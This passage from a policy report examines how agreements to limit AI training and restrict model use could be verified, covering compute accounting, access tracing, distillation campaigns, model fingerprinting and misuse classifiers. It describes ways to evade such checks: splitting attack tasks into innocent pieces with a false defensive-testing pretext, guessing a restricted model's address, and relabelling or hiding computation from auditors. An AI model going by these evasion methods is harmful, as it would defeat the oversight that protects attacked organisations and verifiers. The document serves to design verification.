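The verifier can prove that memory has been wiped by filling it with random data and checking that the machine returns all of it, since this leaves no space for anything else. Doing this every few minutes is still far from feasible. In an early test, the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Keeping long-term storage out of the racks should shorten the process considerably. According to the post on slowing training,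 no known prototype met the thresholds for these measures.

### The claim that chips do only inference

Amodo Design, which hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that verification could prove, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. With such proof, governments could stop training without turning off the services people already use. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan proposes verifying inference first and permitted training later.

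Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. This approach aims to show that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, using sampled recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs together with checks for undeclared computation. Lui writes that verifying that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but would allow some training to continue. She doesn't consider inference-only verification useless or recommend going straight to training verification.

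Inference carries risks too. *notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that a developer could use large amounts of inference to produce very good training data for a stronger model. People could also use an existing model for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, or the model itself might pursue harmful aims once it had enough influence.

The line between inference and training is also less clear than the claim suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and training then adjusts its weights according to the results. A developer could run the attempts on monitored chips, which would correctly record the work as inference, and adjust the weights on a much smaller number of chips elsewhere.

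The larger problem for promises about who uses a model and how much is that the forbidden use is also inference. If the invented developer's research agents ran a trillion tokens off the record, every chip would still have run only the permitted model. An inference-only check would confirm that the developer had kept its promise not to train, but could not show whether it had stayed within the 20 per cent cap.

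The tools for even this narrower check are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

### Compute allocation disclosures

Companies could start sooner with an audited breakdown of their computation, based mainly on their own records. Lifland calls this a verified compute allocation disclosure and argues that almost every plan to slow AI development that stops short of switching off the chips needs one. A company could easily evade even a rule that doesn't mention computation, such as a requirement to monitor AI agents, by turning off the monitoring on chips nobody is watching. The auditor therefore also has to rule out unreported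 computation.

Dean and Larsen set out how this might work. The company keeps a database that accounts for every chip-hour. The entry for a research job identifies its owner, its code and data, any AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started in turn. Entries for the company's own inference sessions link to the research jobs launched from them, so an auditor can trace an agent's conversation to the experiments it led to. Entries for customer traffic record whether the company later trained on it.

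AI classifiers and people then sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capability work, so a company cannot exempt an experiment by pointing out its safety benefits. The company also estimates how much of its computation was idle.

Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure in which 64 per cent of computation goes to capability research and 2 per cent to customer traffic that feeds into training, making a combined capability share of 66 per cent. Other customer traffic takes 19 per cent, misuse classifiers 4 per cent and other research 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. In a second version, for a company that is slowing down, the capability share falls to 20 per cent and the share used to serve customers rises to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in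 which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

Each report would explain the company's method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to the computation they used. If a tenth of that category's computation were really capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If the share were one hundredth, the chance would be 26 per cent. Somebody would still have to recognise such a project from its description.

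A third-party auditor then verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences. They would begin by including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later move them into financial filings or direct regulation. A chief executive who might be liable for an error would have reason to investigate the company's staff. The threat of liability wouldn't stop executives who were willing to lie, or a group of employees who deceived their executives.

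Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that merely publishes its allocation has limited reason to falsify it. Once capability research is capped, each chip-hour the company can hide or relabel gives it an advantage over its rivals. They worry particularly that a company could do this without an outright lie, by using computation outside the company or by classifying capability work as something else. Lifland notes, for example, that a company could do its AI research with a rival's publicly available model. None of that work would run on the company's own chips, so even a perfect account of those chips would miss it. Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies state explicitly that they are not doing such things.

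With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computation, it would be accurate enough to confirm a fall in capability research from 66 to 20 per cent. It would work less well for a 15 per cent cap, because a company that reported 15 per cent might be at 21. Six per cent of the invented developer's chip time, at 15 per cent utilization, would be enough for about 580 billion tokens, more than four times what it would need to break its cap.

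The disclosures are therefore better suited to detecting large changes in how a company uses its chips than small ones. The idle share needs particular attention because a company could use it to hide unlogged work. In Dean and Larsen's example, the idle share is 7 per cent, slightly more than the error they are aiming for. Power sensors and memory challenges could test the reported idle share directly.

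### How nuclear inspectors treat an unexplained remainder

Inspectors of nuclear plants face a similar problem with plutonium and enriched uranium. They measure the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock at the end:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore ask whether the difference is larger than those errors should produce. At a big plant, the errors alone can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a plant handled 8 tonnes a year and its measurements were accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty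 would be 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. To rely less on this calculation, inspectors take stock more often and use seals and cameras to detect removals.

Computation is harder to account for than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can measure every term in their equation, and they expect a remainder near zero if the operator is honest. An inspector of AI chips has to estimate what the chips might have done, and in the invented example 88 per cent of peak capacity is unexplained even before anyone suspects cheating. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium figure can often weigh the material again, but nobody can remeasure an hour of chip time after it has passed, so the sensors have to be in place when the period begins.

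The amount that matters also varies more than it does for plutonium, where the IAEA can use one figure at every plant. For the invented developer, it would take 125 billion hidden tokens to break the cap on internal use, but one hidden session could break the promise about attack code. Compute accounting might eventually help with the cap if the parties could narrow the range of achievable utilization. Before the period starts, they could test the chips together by running the agreed model at different batch sizes, then write the highest utilization into the declaration. Any software change that raised it during the period would require a new test. No realistic improvement would make the remainder small enough to rule out a single hidden session.

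Some nuclear inspection practices transfer more easily than the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs of power meters on site, with the owner watching, so that no live data leaves the building. The owner could open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions. They note that in nuclear inspections, refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation. Under a similar rule, a developer that removed a power sensor couldn't benefit from the gap in the readings.

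## Checking who had access

Even a complete account of the invented developer's chips wouldn't show whose requests they had processed. The developer's log links each session to a key or login, and each key or login to an account, but it can't show whether the person using that key or login belonged to one of the 40 listed organisations or the developer's staff.

### From a key to a person

To find out who ran a session, an inspector has to trace the key to an account and the account to an organisation, then identify which person or program there sent the request.

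| Link | What the inspector relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Key to account | The gateway's record of which account owns the key | A thief has copied the key, or its owner has shared it |
| Account to organisation | The name, address and payment details given at sign-up | The details are false, or belong to a shell company |
| Organisation to end user | The organisation's own logins | The organisation passes on requests from others, or a contractor lets friends in |

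Keys are easy to steal because they are only strings of text, and programmers sometimes leave them in their code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for forgotten keys and passwords. Others in the same loose group stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers, and an attacker used one of the keys for about three weeks to target other organisations. The log would have listed those sessions under the company that owned the key.

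Account sharing is harder to spot because the account holder has agreed to it. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of buying premium subscriptions to American models in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

The end user may not know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. If an inspector had asked those customers whether they had used Claude, they would have said no in good faith.

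### The list, the permissions and the use

The inspector can begin with three sets of accounts. *A* contains the accounts that belong to the agreed users, *P* those that the gateway's settings would admit, and *U* those that used the model. If the developer kept its promise, then:

*U* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *A*

In other words, every account that used the model had permission, and every account with permission belonged to an agreed user. An account in *P* but not in *A* has permission that nobody agreed to, even if it never used the model. An account in *U* but not in *P* either got past the gateway's settings or lost its permission when somebody changed them later. To distinguish these two cases, the developer should commit to its settings every hour, as it does with its usage log. Otherwise it could admit an outsider on day 5, remove the outsider's permission on day 6 and show the inspector a list without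 that account on day 30.

A permission rule may admit everyone in a contractor's workspace, whose membership changes from week to week, and each cloud platform has its own settings. The inspector's software therefore has to work out which accounts each rule admitted on each day. It can do the same for staff accounts, but checking a developer's own employees raises particular problems, which a later section covers.

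The inspector can also look for use that doesn't fit the account. Suppose requests made with a bank's key have only ever come from one city during office hours, and then start arriving all night from another continent. A thief may be using the key, or the bank may have given the job to an AI agent on a rented server, and the inspector can ask the bank which it is.

### Accounts that behave as one

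An outsider who can't get one large account may be able to open thousands of small ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using Claude this way. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says the laboratories used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from distilling Claude.

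Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through networks of false accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. It named each laboratory based on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

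| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence specific to the laboratory, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and kept coordinated timing; metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

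An inspector reading only the usage log would have seen about 24,000 customers, none of them named DeepSeek, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That is an ordinary request, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The inspector could have found that pattern by comparing accounts if the log included the text of the exchanges. Otherwise, the main clue would have been timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

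To identify the laboratory behind the accounts, Anthropic needed evidence beyond the log, such as payment details, staff profiles and other companies' observations. Even a correctly linked group of accounts may belong to a proxy service with many customers. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with unrelated ones. In its September report, Anthropic attributes a further 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and says that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

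Anthropic made these attributions itself. It expressed high confidence in the February findings, but its announcement omitted the addresses, metadata and payment records that an outsider would need to repeat the work. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories, and it used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US agencies' September advisory named six Chinese firms, including all three laboratories. The advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic had said it was sharing its technical indicators with the authorities.

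The laboratories seem to have said little. *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax of Industrial-Scale Model Distillation*, an undated article from the minor outlet AI Newspaper Today, found no detailed public response from any of them. The Chinese government has responded to later claims that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry said that the US had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

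Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the ministry also called the September advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers also saw a lack of evidence for the Kimi K3 claim. None of these replies explains the accounts. A neutral inspector would need to see Anthropic's records to settle the matter.

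Linking accounts can also implicate innocent users, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* accounts, so if the invented developer's 40 organisations had 3,000 accounts in total, there would be about 4.5 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shared a network address by chance, the inspector would find about 450 matches between unrelated accounts. Requiring a second, independent signal with the same odds would reduce the expected number to 0.045. In practice the signals may not be independent, since two small firms in one building could share both a network and a billing agent.

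Thousands of false accounts would stand out on a list of only 40 organisations, so the invented developer's inspector should look for two listed organisations whose accounts behave as if they belonged to one. One might be a front for the other, or both might be running the developer's own research as customer traffic to keep that research under the cap.

### What intermediaries can add

A cloud platform, reseller or contractor may know who sent a request even if the developer knows only which intermediary passed it on. The inspector can ask for the intermediary's records and match them with the developer's log by time and token count. Suppose the log shows that a contractor's key used 2 billion tokens, but the contractor can link only 1.9 billion to named employees. Somebody else may have used the remaining 100 million, or the contractor may keep poor records.

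An intermediary helping the hidden user can falsify its records. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax meant to collect the conversations for training. A check of the shell company's registration might have found nothing wrong, so an inspector would have had to ask who owned the company and why a business with no visible connection to AI development was saving its customers' conversations.

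Some people obtain a model's output without sending the model a request. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries. Access records would not list SenseTime as a user. Whether buying transcripts breaks a promise about who "uses" a model depends on how the parties worded the promise.

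### Requests that ought to fail

All the checks so far rely on settings and records. An inspector can also test the controls directly by sending requests that the gateway should refuse. For example, the inspector could try:

- a key that the developer has cancelled
- a valid account with permission for other models but not this one
- a contractor's login after the contract has ended
- the restricted model's likely name or web address, guessed from those of older models

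Each attempt should fail and leave a record of the refusal. If the record is missing, the log is incomplete. If a request gets through, the inspector has found an open route and can check whether the developer's committed log includes the session. The developer shouldn't know which accounts belong to the inspector, since it could block those and leave the route open for others. The parties need to agree that a successful test doesn't itself count as a breach.

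Such a test might have exposed how outsiders, one of them a contractor's employee, reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Public information about the incident comes mainly from a Bloomberg report of 21 April and Anthropic's short reply. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The outsiders belonged to a private chat group that collects information about unreleased models. They apparently guessed the model's location from the format of Anthropic's other web addresses. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

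*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the leaked information behind that guess came from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* quotes a security executive as saying that the outsiders had reportedly only needed to change a model name. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems.

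The sessions would probably have appeared under the contractor's account in the developer's log. A search of the requests for attack code would have found nothing either. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked for simple things, such as websites, and avoided security questions so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

The public accounts don't make clear whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos Preview. If it didn't, comparing permissions with use could have exposed the outsiders on the first day. If it did, the only unusual thing in the log might have been that somebody was using a restricted security model to build websites. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks later.

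A test from an ordinary customer account might have missed the problem, because the gap was in the contractor's environment. The inspector would have had to run the test from there and from the systems of every other contractor connected to the developer. Each listed organisation also gives many people access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the approved companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

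### Recognising a model from its answers

An intermediary could also sell access to a restricted model under another name. If the inspector suspects that a service is doing this, they can buy access and compare its answers with the restricted model's.

Very short answers can be enough to tell language models apart, because models are bad at being random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 usually picked 47, Llama 3.3 usually picked 53, and Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time. The study gave 165 models ten such tasks, including naming a colour, an animal or a city, in four languages. Each model did each task 30 times in each language, or 15 times for the most expensive models. The study collected 326,047 responses and cost about $34.

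A model's fingerprint is the set of its 40 answer distributions. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions *p* and *q* for each combination, and takes the average:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, their divergence is about 0.31.

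Bruckner measured error rates by splitting each model's answers in two and testing whether the halves matched each other better than they matched halves from other models. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3 per cent of true matches and accepted 7.3 per cent of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 questions, the equal error rate was 10.6 per cent.

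That is good enough to decide which services to investigate further. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 services, ten of which secretly sell the restricted model. At these rates, the test would flag about nine of the ten, along with 72 innocent services. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent services but miss more guilty ones.

One of Bruckner's results resembles the case an inspector would look for. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open Qwen model, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers (0.140). Bruckner presents this as a statistical anomaly, not an accusation of fraud.

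The same model can also look different on another company's servers. In ten of 34 comparisons between providers offering the same model, the distance was greater than those between the most similar 5 per cent of different models. Updated weights, quantization or caching could innocently explain such differences. Token-DiFR's accuracy, measured by AUC, fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference answers came from another provider.

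The method has two other limits that matter for restricted models. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because their replies come from a different process, so his error rates don't apply to them. The inspector also needs reference answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the model isn't on general sale, the developer would have to provide those answers, perhaps from the sealed computers in its data centre.

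A service that relays only some of its traffic could also pass the test. Anthropic says DeepSeek looked for requests from certain coding tools and forwarded a selection of them to Claude. A plain question about random numbers would probably have gone to DeepSeek's own model. The inspector would need to hide its questions inside the kind of work the service was likely to forward.

A match can't show whether the service relays requests to the developer or runs a stolen copy of the weights (covered in a later section). To find out, the inspector could send the service a request containing an unusual sentence and search the developer's log for it. If the sentence appeared, the service must have relayed the request, and the log would identify the account it used. If it didn't, the service might have its own copy, or the log might be incomplete.

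### Identity checks and their costs

Developers can ask for proof of identity before granting access, or only when something looks wrong. Anthropic can require proof when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

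Those stricter checks also burden honest students, independent researchers and small firms, who may not have the paperwork that a bank can easily supply. Anthropic's description of its identity checks gives no error rates. If the invented developer's 40 organisations had 5,000 employees using the model, and a check wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, 50 people would lose access to a tool they were entitled to use. A check against a list of banned people could also lock out somebody who shared a name with someone on it.

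Rules based on location can exclude legitimate users and still let fraudulent ones through. An honest company in China can't buy Claude, but Anthropic says most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Identity checks also reduce privacy. Once a passport is linked to an account, the developer can connect every request from that account to a named person. A full list of users could reveal to a foreign verifier who works on security at a bank. The organisations could keep the names and give the verifier only a cryptographic commitment to the list. They would disclose a person's name only inside the sealed computers, and only if the inspector had picked one of that person's sessions. The inspector would still depend on each organisation to record honestly who was at the keyboard.

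Checking identity doesn't help when an approved person lets others in. The contractor's employee in the Mythos case might have passed any passport check. Tying each key to one machine would make a copied key useless elsewhere, but an employee could still type in requests for friends.

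## Checking what the model was used for

After confirming that a request came from an approved engineer at a listed bank, the inspector still has to find out what the engineer wanted the answer for. The hypothetical developer promised that nobody would use its model to write working attack code for a system whose owner hadn't agreed to a test. But an engineer testing the bank's payment server and a thief attacking it could send identical requests and get the same code back.

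A user can also split a forbidden task into pieces that look permitted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. They broke the attacks into small tasks that seemed innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. An inspector who judged those sessions one at a time might have approved many of them.

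The invented declaration is open to the same trick because it says that no *session* produced working attack code. One session could find the flaw, another could write the code that triggers it, and another could disguise that code as a harmless file. If the user combined the pieces on a laptop, the developer's declaration might still be literally true. The drafters could define a breach as any set of sessions that together supply working attack code, but the inspector would then have to work out which sessions belong together.

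### Content, context and intent

The inspector can read the text of a session to establish what the model produced. They can run any code on a test machine to see whether it works, and can often tell which system it targets, but the text can't show who owns that system. The user may also have lied about having permission, as happened in the 2025 attacks.

Context can fill some of these gaps. Account records may show that the engineer works on the bank's security team. The session's settings show whether the model could only read files or could also connect to other machines. The output's destination is often the best clue, since an agent that sent the code to the bank's own test server was probably doing something different from one that sent it to a hospital. But the inspector can see the destination only if the model delivered the output. If the engineer copied the code and used it elsewhere,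 the inspector can't trace it past the gateway.

Other questions depend on intent. An engineer with permission to test the server might mean to fix the flaw or to sell it, and logs can't show which. The invented declaration avoids this problem because it covers only whether the target's owner had consented, which a signed contract can show. Anthropic's promise that partners would use Mythos Preview for defensive work still depends on the partners' intent.

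The inspector can't rely on the user's word that the target's owner has consented, so somebody has to ask the owner. The drawback is that the owner then learns that a person has been writing attack code for its system. A bank's directors, for example, sometimes hire testers in secret to see whether the bank's security staff will notice, and they wouldn't want the inspector to call those staff.

### Sorting sessions without reading them

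In 2024, Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people used Claude for without having its staff read their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes how Clio works:

1. **Summaries.** An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out names and other personal details.
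2. **Clusters.** Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, so that thousands of requests for help with a spreadsheet end up together.
3. **Filtering.** The model writes a summary of each cluster, and Clio discards clusters with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50.
4. **Privacy audit.** Another model grades each cluster summary from 1, which means that it contains direct identifiers such as names, to 5, which means that it contains only general details.

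The original system also arranged the clusters in a hierarchy so that analysts could browse from broad topics to narrow ones. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics Anthropic knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

Clio's clusters are useful for checking a claim about what *most* use is for. If the invented developer had promised that at least half its customers' sessions would be defensive security work, the clusters could give a reasonable estimate of that share. They are much less useful for finding rare violations, because the privacy filter removes small clusters. If 200 forbidden sessions were spread across five kinds of attack, with 40 sessions each, Clio could discard all five clusters.

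The filter also depends on the conversations in a cluster coming from different people. Somebody who opened enough accounts could fill a cluster with invented conversations similar to one person's, and then look for that person's details in the summary. The original paper, *Clio* (2024), acknowledges that personal details might get past several stages if the same weakness affects them all. The system relies on regular audits and newer models to reduce this risk.

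Automated sorting has since become ordinary practice. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations that no researcher read. They tested the classifiers on public conversations that people had also labelled. The classifiers matched the human labels more closely on whether a message was about work than on its topic, and the people often disagreed with one another about topics too. An inspector therefore can't expect software to apply a category consistently when people disagree about what belongs in it.

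Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its misuse detectors. The detectors had sometimes flagged *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing how much damage a monster could do, and job seekers who wanted help with a CV, because CVs contain personal information. Ordinary programming questions about security or networks could look like hacking attempts. In the invented example, where many customers work in security, this kind of mistake would be common.

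### Two hundred sessions in 20 million

Suppose 200 of the invented developer's 20 million sessions broke the rule on attack code. A classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden sessions | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Innocent sessions | about 20,000 | about 19,980,000 | 19,999,800 |

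Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true, even though the classifier judges innocent sessions correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. The share of sessions that are forbidden is called the base rate. If π is the base rate, *s* the share of forbidden sessions that the classifier catches and *f* the share of innocent sessions that it flags, the chance that an alarm is true is:

*P* = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

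Here π is 0.00001, so *P* is about 0.94 per cent. For at least half the alarms to be true, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one innocent session in 100,000.

The total number of alarms doesn't help much either. A developer with no forbidden sessions would also get about 20,000 alarms, give or take roughly 140 by chance. The 190 true alarms would hardly stand out from that variation, and nobody would know the false-alarm rate precisely enough to subtract the false alarms.

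A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is within the range that real filters have reached. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained mainly to block help with chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the invented developer would have 76,000 false alarms. Its sessions are also far longer than ordinary chats, which gives a filter more chances to make a mistake.

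#### A second review

The inspector could have a slower, more careful model check every flagged session. If this second model kept 95 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 180 true and 200 false alarms would remain, so nearly half would be true. However, the inspector would miss another nine or ten forbidden sessions. The flagged sessions contain about 8 billion tokens, so reading them all would add only about 0.1 per cent to the developer's token total.

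The gain depends on the second model making different mistakes. Two models from the same family may both flag a security lesson as an attack. If the second model kept 10 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 2,000 of them would remain, and only about 8 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true.

People could then examine the difficult cases, but reading them in full would take too long. At 250 words a minute, an average session of 400,000 tokens would take 20 hours, and 380 such sessions would take almost four working years. Much of that text repeats earlier steps, so the software could show the reviewer only the final code, the target and the passages that triggered the alarm. The reviewer would then depend on the software to choose the right passages. A later section covers how far a verifier can trust that software.

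#### Grouping alarms by account

Forbidden use may also be concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose the 20 million sessions came from 3,000 accounts of equal size, and four of those accounts ran all 200 forbidden sessions. An innocent account would average about seven false alarms, while each guilty account would have about 54 alarms in total. If the inspector investigated every account with at least 20 alarms, the inspector would almost certainly investigate all four guilty accounts and, if false alarms fell at random, probably no innocent ones.

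In practice, false alarms are concentrated in accounts whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A team that writes attack code all day, with its clients' permission, might set off the classifier in 5 per cent of its sessions. If it ran an average number of sessions, it would set off more than 300 alarms, about six times as many as a guilty account. The inspector should therefore compare each account with others used for similar work, or with its own past use.

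Grouping also fails if each forbidden session comes from a different account, because one extra alarm doesn't stand out among seven. Linking accounts, as in the previous section, could restore the pattern and also help with tasks that a user has split up. A reviewer who saw an account search for a flaw, write code to trigger it and then disguise a file might recognise an attack that looked harmless in three separate reviews.

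Better classifiers and grouping can make it likely that an inspector catches somebody who breaks the rule repeatedly. But they can't show that no forbidden session took place, because the second reviewer never sees the ten sessions that the first classifier missed.

### Which work makes AI more capable

A cap on capability research requires a different judgement about purpose, because an auditor has to separate that research from the company's other work. Dean and Larsen count experiments to improve algorithms, generating and filtering data, training, and any internal use of models that supports these as capability research. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains through work outside it.

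Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a standard definition for laws or voluntary commitments. They want it to meet three conditions:

- Restricting the computation spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true even if companies change or relabel their work to get round the definition.
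- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

Counting *all* work by an AI company would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield consider this simple rule but prefer exclusions, because companies could use their remaining computation to make AI safer and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exclusions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

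Westover and Sheffield don't expect to identify exactly which activities will improve AI, and they would rather count too much than too little. In the invented example, lawyers and sales staff used 400 billion of the 1.5 trillion internal tokens. Suppose another 800 billion were clearly used to improve AI, and the remaining 300 billion could be either safety work or capability work. Capability work would make up 10 per cent of all tokens if the auditor left out the uncertain 300 billion, and 13.75 per cent if the auditor included them. An auditor who followed Westover and Sheffield's preference would report 13.75 per cent.

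The doubtful work might include cases like these:

| Activity | Reason to exclude it | How it could still speed up AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a new model deceives its users | It is safety research | The results also show which training method worked best |
| Finding out why a model makes a certain error | It helps people understand and control the model | Engineers use the answer to build a stronger model |
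| Improving a coding product for customers | It is product development | The company's own researchers use the product |
| Serving customers | It gives outsiders access | The company trains on the conversations |

Dean and Larsen count the traffic in the last case towards capabilities, even if the company trains only on a paraphrase of it. How to classify the other cases depends on how narrow the activity is, and a company may describe its own project as narrower than it was. An auditor could ask how the results were used. If the team that trains the next model changed its methods because of the deception tests, the tests were no longer only a safety check.

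Leaning towards false positives makes cheating harder but can discourage useful work. Under a tight cap, a company that had to count a doubtful safety project would have a reason to cancel it and use the allowance for a more profitable experiment. Leaning towards false negatives would give companies a reason to describe experiments as safety research, and a slowdown would give them more room to do so. In Dean and Larsen's example, research outside the capability category and misuse classifiers each rise from 4 to 11 per cent of computation when the company slows down.

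Mistakes also have different consequences under the two kinds of rule. A company loses some of its allowance if an auditor counts a harmless project towards a cap, whereas a customer may face an accusation if an inspector mistakes a defender's session for an attack. Westover and Sheffield can also ignore activities that use little computation, because those barely affect a total. An inspector looking for attack code can't ignore them, because a short session may be enough to write it.

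### When nobody keeps the text

In Dean and Larsen's log format, a session under zero data retention has an entry with its account, time and token count, but no transcript. The log also keeps no transcript of the company's misuse monitor's work if the text it examined was subject to zero data retention.

An inspector can learn something about the kind of work from the number, length and timing of requests. Thousands of short requests at regular intervals probably come from a program. A session in which the model rereads a growing text at every step is probably an agent's. But an agent attacking a bank's server can leave the same counts as one testing it with permission.

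These counts may be enough for a cap on capability research. The auditor mainly needs to know that the customer is a real outside company and that the developer didn't train on the traffic or get the results back. Payment records and the training data can help the auditor check both. If the developer did train on sessions it had promised not to keep, it would also have broken its contract with the customer.

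The verifier has less reason to accept missing transcripts for the developer's own sessions, because no customer's privacy is at stake. Dean and Larsen's format allows an internal session to have no transcript if it is labelled zero retention, and a developer could apply that label to the research it most wanted to hide. The verifier could instead insist on a transcript for every internal session, kept in the developer's data centre.

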